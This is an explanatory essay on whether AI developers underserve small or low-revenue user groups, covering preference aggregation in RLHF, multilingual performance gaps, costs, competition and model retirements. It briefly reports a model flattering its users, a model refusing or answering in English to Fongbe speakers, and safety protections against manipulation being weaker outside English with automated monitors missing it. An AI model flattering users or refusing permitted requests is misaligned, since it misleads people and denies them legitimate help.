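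Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model distributes benefits unfairly. Their data support the premise that people disagree, but the two didn't measure how much anyone loses when the model suits someone else. The respondents were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each, and a person who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed.

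They also fact-checked a sample of 50 conversations from the survey and found two in which the person had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. So people's choices can be a poor guide even to their own wishes, whether or not they belong to the majority.

### The reply: total benefit holds up fairly well

One reply to all this is that training on a single reward model still does a decent job for users as a whole. To judge that, Gölz and colleagues adapted a measure called distortion from the theory of voting:

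distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit achieved

A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example with 100 raters, the best single answer gives a total of 200 and the trained model gives 80, so the distortion is 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues studied the worst case, assuming that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values. They put those values on a scale from 0 to 1 and used a number β for how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. If each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below:

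(β / 2) × (exp(β) + 1) / (exp(β) − 1)

This limit is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. It rises because consistent raters reveal less about how strongly they feel. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF can do far worse, with worst-case distortion that can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its earlier behavior.

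*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the model tended to give before the training. A mismatch could arise if a company reused comparisons of another model's answers. When the two sets of answers match, the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to β, which is the best any method can guarantee apart from a constant factor. When they differ, the loss grows with the size of the mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The analysis assumes that the developer caps extreme reward scores. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that diverse user preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down.

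This is a good answer to the fear that diverse preferences make the method collapse, and it suggests having raters compare the model's own answers as a precaution. But it measures RLHF against the best result that comparisons allow, which isn't very good. If the values in the 100-rater example are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its inconsistent raters have a β of 10. The model would still choose A and deliver 40% of the achievable benefit, which is well within the guarantee. These are worst-case results, however, and the average loss among real users could be much smaller.

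### How the total can hide a group

A high total can also leave a minority very poorly served. Suppose 95 people gain 10 each from answer A and nothing from B, while five gain 10 each from B and nothing from A. Always giving A produces a total of 950. No single answer does better, so the distortion is 1, the best possible value, even though the five people get nothing. If the company had to give everyone the same answer, leaving them out wouldn't be neglect. But if it could recognize the five and give them B, the total would rise to 1,000.

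Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) take up that second possibility in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They point out that Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to groups within it, and that companies often know something about their users. Their method learns a separate mix of answers for each group and blends the mixes for people who belong to several groups. In theory, every group then gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best fixed mix for that group.

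Brodkey and colleagues tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, trained on those comparisons, and measured satisfaction using the ratings of people they had held back. They looked at six overlapping groups, including some defined by age, gender and knowledge of coffee. With Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, which means the group got roughly 78% of the satisfaction its own best mix would have given. The new method reduced the distortion to 1.08, which raised that share to roughly 93%.

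Choosing coffees at random gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.12, so learning the population's preferences left that group worse off than random choice, even though it raised overall satisfaction. Brodkey and colleagues compared their method with Nash learning, not ordinary RLHF, and chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots. But the study uses real preferences to show how a minority can lose even if Oko and colleagues are right about the population as a whole.

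### Remedies and what they cost

Several methods are meant to protect minorities, and their results differ greatly. The table shows the results of five approaches for the original example, in which 80 people gain 1 each from A and 20 people gain 10 each from B.

| What the developer aims for | How often the model gives A | Benefit to the 80 | Benefit to the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score from one reward model | Always | 80 | 0 | 80 |
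| Highest average benefit | Never | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 91% of the time | 73 | 18 | 91 |
| Answers in proportion to support | 80% of the time | 64 | 40 | 104 |
| A different answer for each group | Always for the 80, never for the 20 | 80 | 200 | 280 |

A developer who wants the highest average benefit can train a separate reward model for each type of user, average their scores, and train the final model on the result. Shirali and colleagues note that this requires extra training and storage for every type. The developer also has to know which ratings came from the same type of user, though knowing only that two choices came from the same person allows a partial correction. Shirali and colleagues offer a simpler method, with only one reward model, for cases where every type of user has rated every pair of answers, but it has to discard every pair on which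 the types disagree. In a test with three simulated types, this method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the model to give the worst-off group the best result possible. The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. This sorted all the simulated users correctly within four rounds. The developer then trains the language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected score and improving the answers for that group. In their tests, results for the majority got little or no worse. The table shows a less attractive case, in which the model mostly gives A because the 80 people gain so little from A that they count as the worst off.

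Shirali and colleagues also object to this approach because comparisons show only the difference in value between two answers. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit the data equally well, but could change which group looks worst off and therefore whom the training helps. They accept that a policymaker might still have good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight, and regard that as a social rather than a technical question.

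Kim and colleagues' method gives each answer roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best. It needs no information about who belongs to which group, because it infers the possible group sizes from the comparisons alone. With more than two answers, several sets of group sizes may fit the same comparisons, so the guarantee is only approximate. Which answer a user gets is also partly random, so a person who strongly prefers B gets it only one time in five. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for changes that improve results for every user. That would rule out sacrificing a minority, but there may be few such changes where groups want opposite things.

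Personalization does best in the table because nobody has to share an answer. Gârbacea writes that a developer can train a small add-on to the model for each user, store a numerical summary of each user's preferences, or put a description of those preferences into the text the model reads before it answers. She reports that personalized models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a test of personalized writing and prediction. Add-ons can change a model's behavior more deeply but need training and storage, while written descriptions need no training but mostly affect style. Gârbacea acknowledges that a model that adapts to its users may manipulate them or shut out views they dislike, and she would keep the same safety limits for everyone.

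Personalization is also the remedy that has clearly reached products. Brodkey and colleagues note that chatbots with user accounts already draw on custom instructions, settings and memory of earlier conversations. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that developers haven't yet applied methods based on voting theory or plural values to widely available models, though they add that companies disclose little about this part of their training. OpenAI has not described separate reward signals for different groups of users.

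The difference in cost may help explain this. Each extra reward model needs raters from the group it serves, a fixed cost that the company must recover under the break-even condition described earlier. Brodkey and colleagues' method also needs members of each group, because the accuracy of its guarantee for a group depends on how many of them the company has sampled. If a group makes up one user in a thousand, the company would have to sample about a million users at random to find a thousand members. By contrast, a box for custom instructions costs the company the same however many groups use it, and each user does the work of explaining what they want.

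That work is easiest for people who write fluently and know what to ask for. It also helps only with things the model can already do. A user can get shorter answers from a chatbot by asking once, but if the chatbot writes poor Yoruba, asking for better Yoruba is unlikely to fix the problem.

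## The case that general progress will reach these groups anyway

A chatbot's Yoruba can improve even if nobody at the company works on Yoruba. Models keep getting more capable and cheaper to run, and optimists expect small and low-revenue groups to benefit along with everyone else. They can point to skills that carry over from one language to another, falling prices, competition between companies, and local developers who adapt models that others paid to develop.

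### Skills that carry over between languages

Training a model in one language often improves it in others, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. A model that has learned long division from English textbooks only needs enough Yoruba to understand the question and write the answer. In 2025, Anthropic traced the processing inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model sometimes represents ideas in a form that several languages share. According to The Decoder, when someone asks for the opposite of "small" in English, Chinese or French, the model first activates a shared concept and then produces the word in the right language.

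Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, measured transfer between languages in post-training. They trained each of five open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 22 mixtures of up to ten languages, separately for two tasks. The tasks were solving school math problems and choosing the right command to send to another program. Every language in a mixture had the same examples in translation, so adding a language added no new problems. The table shows the median gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding one other language to English-only training.

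| Language tested | Software commands | Math |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Other non-English languages | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| English | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Training mixtures with more languages helped more. In the biggest models, training on six or nine other languages worked at least as well for Spanish and Japanese as training on English plus the language being tested. Machine-translated examples were good enough to produce gains, so a developer could add a language without commissioning new material.

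Transfer is weaker for low-resource languages, where it would be most useful. For languages such as Swahili, training on nine other languages matched direct training in only 62.5% of cases and never beat it. Dhaliwal and colleagues therefore recommend collecting at least some data in such languages. Their models were also pretrained on a great deal of multilingual text, and a rarely written language has little text to contribute. Machine translation has the same problem, since a model trained on little text in a language will produce poor translations.

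In pretraining, languages can even hinder each other. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others when a model learns two at once. A score of zero means the second language makes no difference. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so the average pairing did some harm. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. These results probably look worse than Dhaliwal and colleagues' because pretraining has to teach the languages themselves, whereas post-training teaches tasks to a model that already knows them.

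Longpre and colleagues also estimated that serving four times as many languages, without losing quality in any of them, requires 2.74 times as much data in total and a model 1.4 times as large. That is 32% less data per language, which helps where text is scarce. But training takes about 3.8 times as much computing, an increase almost in proportion to the number of languages, and the larger model costs more to run for everyone.

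### Cheaper answers

In the Epoch AI article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of math, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a service that now costs 100 times what a group can pay would be affordable in under two years.

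Suppose a user in a poor country brings in $3 a year, while answering their questions costs $13. The company loses $10 on each such user, so it has no commercial reason to attract more. The table assumes that this cost falls 13-fold each year and shows how many new users a $2 million improvement would have to attract to pay for itself within a year.

| | Running cost per user | Margin per user | New users needed |
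|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $13.00 | −$10.00 | No number is enough |
| After one year | $1.00 | $2.00 | 1,000,000 |
| After two years | $0.08 | $2.92 | 684,000 |
| After three years | $0.01 | $2.99 | 668,000 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes when the running cost drops below $3. After that, the company still has to recover the fixed cost, which would take about 667,000 new users even if answers were free to produce. Falling running costs can therefore make it profitable to serve 50 million people with little money, but they do almost nothing for a group of 20,000. Some fixed costs, such as machine translation, will fall too, but recording speech and paying human raters are unlikely to get cheaper nearly as fast.

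The decline may also be slower for the people who have waited longest. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability. At the slower rate, the company in the example would still need about 8.5 million new users after one year. The rate also varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one math test and 3.2-fold on another. Some of the decline may be temporary because, as a reader named Nils Lehr commented under Roodman and Bye's article, companies may be using investors' money to sell below cost.

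None of their five tests measures how well a model handles different languages, and the cheap models that poor users can afford may be weakest at this. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model that OpenAI released in July 2026, with the flagship the company had released eleven weeks earlier. Luna cost a fifth as much per token and scored higher on 9 of 23 tests, including 7 of the 10 on professional work and agent tasks. It scored only 41.3% on recalling details from very long texts, against 81.5% for the flagship.

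Kaliaperumal observes that Luna's wins came "exactly where the economic value is". If companies make models cheaper while protecting the abilities that business customers pay for, performance in languages that bring in little revenue could suffer. The gap between Anthropic's smaller and larger models in Yoruba, described earlier, fits this pattern. So does a result from Dhaliwal and colleagues, whose smallest model got slightly worse at software commands once they trained it on more than four or five languages. This lag still shrinks if each year's cheap model matches last year's flagship in every language, but we can't tell from the price data whether it does.

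### Competition for users

The leading companies now make models of very similar quality. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the top four were within 25 points of each other on a popular ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. A gap that small means people would prefer the first-placed model's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. A company that can't win customers through general quality might try to win them by serving a neglected group better.

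*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when competition serves every user well. In the paper's model, AI providers want to influence what people do. For example, a drug maker's medical assistant might favor the company's products. Each provider first decides how its AI will talk to each user, and each user then picks the provider whose AI helps them most.

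Their main condition, Weak Market Alignment, links what providers want with what users want. Leaving out constants, it requires that:

provider's benefit ≈ sum over users of (λ × *F*)

user's benefit ≈ sum over providers of (*w* × *F*)

*F* measures how much a provider likes what a user ends up doing. The weight λ is how much the provider cares about that user, and *w* is how much the same outcome contributes to the user's own benefit. Neither weight can be negative, and every user must have at least one provider for which both are positive.

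Suppose a traveler cares equally about price and comfort. One travel assistant earns more when she books a cheaper hotel, and another earns more when she books a more comfortable one, so neither's incentives fully match her interests. If both give her bad advice, either could win her over with the best advice. To be better for her, that advice must improve price or comfort, so at least one assistant would earn more by offering it. The market therefore can't settle on bad advice.

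Collina and colleagues prove that when providers can treat each user differently, every user does nearly as well in every stable outcome as they would with an AI that is entirely on their side and uses the information the providers have in common. This guarantee can fail if everyone has to get the same AI. In one of their examples, two providers each care more about keeping one user uninformed than about informing the other, and both end up revealing nothing.

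The condition fails for a user whom no provider cares about, because λ is then zero for every provider. Most users are worth at least a little to someone, perhaps as an audience for advertising or as future customers. But the guarantee becomes very weak when λ is small. A user's shortfall can be as large as:

2 × ε₁ + 2 × ε₂ × sum over providers of (*w* / λ)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors in the user's and the provider's formulas. If ε₁ is zero, ε₂ is 0.01, and two providers each have a *w* of 0.5 and a λ of 0.5, the user loses at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.01 instead, the limit is 2, which is above the scale's maximum, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In Collina and colleagues' analysis, a newcomer who breaks the condition gets no guarantee, but the existing users keep theirs.

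The model also leaves out the cost of improving service. In the model, a provider will help a user for any gain at all, whereas a real company compares the gain with the cost of the data. Because the benchmark uses only information that the providers already share, it would be low for Pashto speakers if no company had good Pashto data. The theorem gives a reason to expect companies to offer users what they already know how to offer, but not to expect that companies will learn more.

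Collina and colleagues tested their condition on American opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of models matched each group's opinions better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the fit. But the researchers assumed that providers care equally about every group, so the test can't show what happens to groups that bring in less money.

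Companies may all compete for the same customers, as radio stations did in Berry and colleagues' study. Stanford HAI expects competitive pressure to shift towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. Kaliaperumal describes companies that deliberately specialize, but his examples are coding and other work done by AI agents, which businesses pay well for.

### Adapting a model that someone else built

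A local firm may be able to serve a group that large AI companies neglect. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download one of these open-weight models and train it further. The firm then pays only for the additional training. If adapting a model costs $100,000 and each customer brings in $3 a year after running costs, the firm needs about 33,000 customers to recover its money in a year, compared with 667,000 for a $2 million project. It may also accept a profit that a company the size of Google would ignore.

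Longpre and colleagues found that, for a single language, adapting an existing multilingual model gave better results than training a new one until the developer had between 144 and 283 billion tokens to train on, depending on the language. Few low-resource languages have anywhere near that much text. However, a specialized model may beat a general one. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on a family of related languages often did better than models trained on unrelated ones.

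The available models are also good. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models overall. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between open and closed models had reopened that year. By July 2026, according to Kaliaperumal, the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had nearly closed it again, scoring 93.4% on a test of repairing real software, compared with 97.0% for the leader. These measures are general, so they don't show how much work remains for a given language.

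Local developers face the same small market as everyone else. If the group has 20,000 members, they bring in $60,000 a year, and the $100,000 project loses money unless the improvement lasts about 20 months. If the members can't pay at all, cheap adaptation helps only when a charity or government covers the cost.

The prospect of general progress can discourage firms from building models for small groups. A firm that expects the next version of ChatGPT to speak decent Yoruba will hesitate to spend $100,000 on a Yoruba model today, because it could lose its customers before it has recovered the money. If the new ChatGPT then handles Yoruba poorly, Yoruba speakers will have neither a good general model nor a dedicated one.

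### Features that everyone ends up buying

A more ambitious claim is that companies would make more money if they designed for neglected users from the start. *Beyond Ethics* (Unnikrishnan, Guerra Adames and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "inclusive innovation dividend" and applies it to medical AI. It points out that audiobooks began in 1934 as a service for people with impaired vision and are now an $8.1 billion market in which most customers have no disability. About 5% of college students have learning disabilities that require assistive technology, but 26% choose to use text-to-speech software.

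These examples show that a feature built for a few people can turn out to be useful to many, but not how often that happens, because Unnikrishnan and colleagues chose successes and didn't count the products that stayed small. The audiobook example also fits poorly with an argument about commercial incentives, since a public body, the National Library Service, introduced the technology, and a company that had paid for it in 1934 would have waited a very long time for a return.

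Their medical evidence often concerns benefits to patients rather than income. They cite remote eye screening in rural India, which costs $1,320 for each additional year of healthy life, and a Google partnership that aims to provide six million screenings in India and Thailand, free to patients. Both may be excellent uses of money, but neither shows that the work raises profits.

The claim is most plausible for features that other people can use directly, such as reading text aloud or working on a slow connection. Better performance in Yoruba does little directly for someone who speaks only English. It could help indirectly, since Dhaliwal and colleagues found that adding a second language usually improved results in English too. But almost any second language might have had that effect, and the gains for English and other widely used languages leveled off as more languages were added. A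 company that cares only about its English-speaking customers therefore has a reason to train on a few other languages, but not to keep adding more.

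## How large the gaps are and whether revenue explains them

A neglected group gets worse service than it could have had. Several of the gaps in service that worried people in 2025 have nearly closed.

### What has closed

Anthropic publishes its models' exam scores in fifteen languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. The table shows five of these languages for the strongest and weakest models Anthropic listed in October 2025 and in November 2026.

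| Language | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Haiku 3.5 (2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 72.9% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 64.7% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 46.1% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

In 2025, models' Yoruba scores ranged from 46.1% to 78.9% of their English scores. Even Haiku 5.5 now comes closer to its English score than any model on the 2025 list did.

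Some of this improvement may come from changes in the test. In 2025 Anthropic used a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages. In 2026 it used Global-MMLU, a version covering 42 languages, and ran the models at their maximum reasoning setting, which costs more than an ordinary answer. It also left out questions that a model didn't answer or that a safety filter blocked, up to 1.7% of the total. These changes don't explain the gap of more than 11 points between Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 in Yoruba, because both models took the same test under the same settings.

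Anthropic doesn't say how much of the improvement came from skills that carry over between languages and how much from work on Yoruba itself. Either way, the results fit the optimists' case, at least for languages that a company tests.

### What exam scores miss

Yoruba is one of the better-documented African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the continent's languages by available text, machine translation quality, number of speakers and whether a country where people speak them has a national AI policy. It puts Yoruba in the top group, which has 15 languages. Another 43 are in two middle groups, and the rest of Africa's more than 2,000 languages are in the bottom group, mainly because the standard translation test doesn't include them.

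Azime and colleagues also report results on AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven kinds of task in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 81.0 in English and averaged 67.0 in the African languages. The gap was about 3 points for recognizing what a user was asking for and more than 22 points for math. Newer models probably do better, so these figures describe the situation in early 2025.

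The gap between two African languages can be larger than the average gap between African languages and English. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked speakers of two West African languages to rate translations from English by three commercial models released in 2024 and 2025. Translations into Hausa, which has 58 million speakers, scored between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, while those into Fongbe, which has 2.3 million, scored between 1.0 and 2.2. The test used only 50 sentences and three raters per language, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. Azime and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often refused or replied in English when they wrote to it in Fongbe.

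Exams also consist of separate questions, whereas people usually talk to a chatbot over several turns. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested nine models on 14 games in 30 languages, mostly European. In one game, a model describes a word without using a list of forbidden words, and a second copy of the model has to guess it. The score, out of 100, combines how often a model finishes a game within the rules and how well it plays. The table gives results for two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and two open-weight ones.

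| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| Estonian | 92.3 | 81.8 | 65.5 | 31.5 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 12.3 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 19.3 |

The commercial models did well even in small languages, while the open-weight models often did very badly. In every official language of the European Union, both commercial models beat all seven open-weight models. This weakens the hope that local firms will adapt open models for small languages, because a firm working in Irish would have to start with a much weaker model than one working in Estonian.

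Models usually cost more to run in other languages than in English, even when they perform well. Across all nine models, the median language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. In Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much to run as in English and achieved 58% of its English score.

Safety is harder to assess because developers test it in few languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, states that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a handful of widely written languages. The brief also describes a joint test by Singapore and several other governments, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Protections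 against users trying to trick a model into misbehaving were the weakest, especially outside English. Automated judges also disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, so a company relying on them may not notice that a model is unsafe in those languages. Companies have acknowledged the shortage of multilingual tests, including in the New Delhi commitments of February 2026.

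A model may also behave differently in another language without making more mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) examined 309,815 conversations in the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai. A Claude model checked each conversation for 339 values, such as warmth or accuracy, and Anthropic combined the results into four scales, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and affirmed people's ideas, and the most rigor in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi may therefore get more praise and fewer objections than someone who asks in Russian.

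These differences may or may not be a disadvantage. Norms of politeness vary between languages, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused the differences or whether users want them. The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the labeling model belongs to the same family as the models under study. It may rate warmth differently across languages, and Anthropic's check on 800 translated conversations couldn't rule that out. The study also leaves out every language below the top 20, where the differences could be larger.

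### Who uses AI

If models work badly in a language, fewer of its speakers may use them. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, using Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries. In countries whose dominant language is low-resource, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

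Many of these countries are also poor and have limited internet access, which would reduce the use of AI in any language. Misra and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the comparison countries that most resembled the low-resource group in income, electricity, internet access and age. Using a regression, they then estimated that 12.1% of people in the low-resource group would use AI if their country's language were better resourced, compared with an actual 10.0% in this analysis. The difference of 2.1 points is about a fifth of the current number of users, which is where the study's headline figure of 20% comes from. It is also less than a fifth of the original gap of 11.4 points, so most of that gap is associated with income, infrastructure and age.

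The estimate is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in users runs from 4% to 38%, and the weighting leaves the equivalent of only about 21 comparison countries. Misra and colleagues tried three other methods and got differences of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but two of those results were barely compatible with no effect. They found no clear change in the gap from 2024 to 2025.

The country labels are also crude. Nigeria and Kenya count as high-resource, presumably because of English, so millions of Yoruba and Swahili speakers are in the comparison group. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although the paper's list puts Indonesian in the middle category. Alternative labels gave similar or larger gaps, which is some reassurance. But the study didn't measure how well AI works in each country, so it can't show that poor quality keeps people away. Misra and colleagues call better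 datasets "the only solution", but their regression doesn't test that.

National averages also hide differences within countries. The Center for Global Development notes that people in countries with little AI use are more likely than others to use Claude for programming, probably because the early adopters there are wealthy. A country's figures could therefore rise while its poorest people gained nothing. The Center suggests that AI companies publish how many requests they receive in each language, how often users give up, and whether users have cheap or expensive phones. The companies already have much of this data, and it would show more directly than any exam whether models are meeting poor people's needs.

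### Speech, disability and dialect

Some groups get poor service in a language that models handle very well. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, from March 2025, compared how accurately several systems transcribed people reading and speaking English. The average error rate was 0.7% for Americans and 14.3% for people whose first language was Vietnamese. Among non-native groups, the systems made the fewest errors on Hindi speakers.

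People who stutter also have trouble with voice assistants, and more so when the stutter is severe. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) argues that the usual tests can hide part of the problem. Most researchers compare a transcript with what the speaker meant to say, so a system that removes repeated sounds gets a good score. Removing them suits someone dictating an email but not a speech therapist who needs a record of the stutter.

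Improving such a system may not be expensive. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) describes training Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recognition model, on artificial stuttered speech, after which it made fewer errors on both stuttered and fluent speech. Real stutters may be harder to recognize than artificial ones, but if the method works in practice, a developer wouldn't need to record thousands of people. A lower cost would make it more likely that leaving out the improvement is neglect.

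There is less evidence about other disabilities. *AccessEval* (2025) tested whether two small open models gave better answers when the prompt included a list of assistive technologies, such as devices that speak for the user. Adding a list costs almost nothing. Scores rose in 8 of 12 cases for questions about speech impairments, but the test was preliminary and an AI judge did the scoring. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025) audited how well models take disabled people into account, using a small set of general questions in English.

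Models also make more mistakes in some dialects. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that three models had answered correctly in Standard American English and rewrote them in other varieties of English. On a general-knowledge exam, the models then got between 8% and 16% of the questions wrong in African American English and between 9% and 19% wrong in Indian English. On a science test, the losses were under 3%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of dialect, because the models started with a perfect score and could only lose points, and rewording the questions in standard English would probably have produced some errors too.

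*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. A model's ability to recognize features of the dialect poorly predicted whether it used them in its replies. The study attributes this to the way training data represents dialects. It is unclear whether speakers want a chatbot to imitate them, so this difference, like the one in warmth in Hindi, may not be a fault that a company should pay to fix.

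### One user in a thousand

Companies seldom explain which users they have decided not to serve. OpenAI came close when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It first removed the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Some subscribers relied on it for creative work or preferred its warmth. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model for good because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It acknowledged that this would frustrate some people, but said it would then be able to focus on "improving the models most people use today".

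The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for those subscribers. If the 0.1% refers to all users, roughly 2% of those who could choose the model still chose it. With 900 million users, that would be about 900,000 people.

GPT-4o's retirement shows that OpenAI considers a group's size when it decides what to maintain, even if the group can pay. It is weaker evidence of neglect. OpenAI had used these subscribers' feedback to improve later models and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. GPT-4o had also flattered its users, so what they liked about it may not always have been good for them. Outsiders don't know what it would have cost to keep the model running.

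According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses and educational institutions could use GPT-4o in their customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, seven weeks after ordinary subscribers lost access. They may have needed longer to adapt, but they are also valuable customers. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also cited "limited usage" when announcing the retirement of two more models, which was meant to help the company better serve its newest ones.

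OpenAI has apparently also favored some uses over others in training. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other ChatGPT Models Next Month*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged complaints about GPT-5.2's writing. He said the team had put reasoning, programming and the use of software tools first. Businesses pay well for these abilities, though the summary doesn't say that revenue was the reason.

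### Does speakers' income predict quality?

If weak revenue causes the gaps between languages, richer speakers should get better service than poorer ones even when their languages have the same amount of text. Several studies come close to testing this.

The best-known study, *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It examined what best predicts the number of research papers about a language. The combined income of a language's speakers predicted both whether it had any papers and how many it had better than the number of speakers did. But the number of papers doesn't measure the quality of the technology, and the analysis didn't control for the amount of text available in each language. The income figures were also rough. Nahuatl speakers are 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Blasi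 and colleagues credited them with 1.3% of its national income, although they may well earn less than the average Mexican.

In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) did take data into account. They counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and combined many indicators into two scores for each language. One score mostly reflects available data, and the other reflects social and digital conditions, including internet access, education and human development. Each score predicted the number of models even when the other was held fixed.

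This suggests that data doesn't fully explain the gaps, but it doesn't show that revenue explains the rest. Internet access and education help people build models themselves, regardless of what a company could earn from them. When Occhini and colleagues tested the indicators individually against one another, the number of speakers, two measures of available data and the existence of a Bible translation were clear predictors, but no measure of income was.

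The number of models on Hugging Face is also weak evidence about commercial decisions, because academics and volunteers build many of them. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Latin and Ancient Greek have no native speakers to sell subscriptions to, yet they have far more models than would be expected from their numbers of speakers.

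Hakimov and colleagues come closer to the question, since they measured how well models perform. They compared each language's score with its economic footprint:

footprint = sum over countries of (national income × share of people who speak the language)

All seven open-weight models tended to do better in languages with a larger footprint. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings, but only the two strongest were statistically significant. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the correlations were −0.13 and −0.02, so their quality was almost unrelated to footprint. The pattern was the same for the amount of text on the web, where the correlation was 0.72 for the open-weight models and close to zero for both commercial ones.

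GPT-5.4 plays as well in Maltese as in English, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have strong commercial reasons to favor large markets. This counts equally against a simple revenue explanation and the view that a shortage of public text makes good service impossible.

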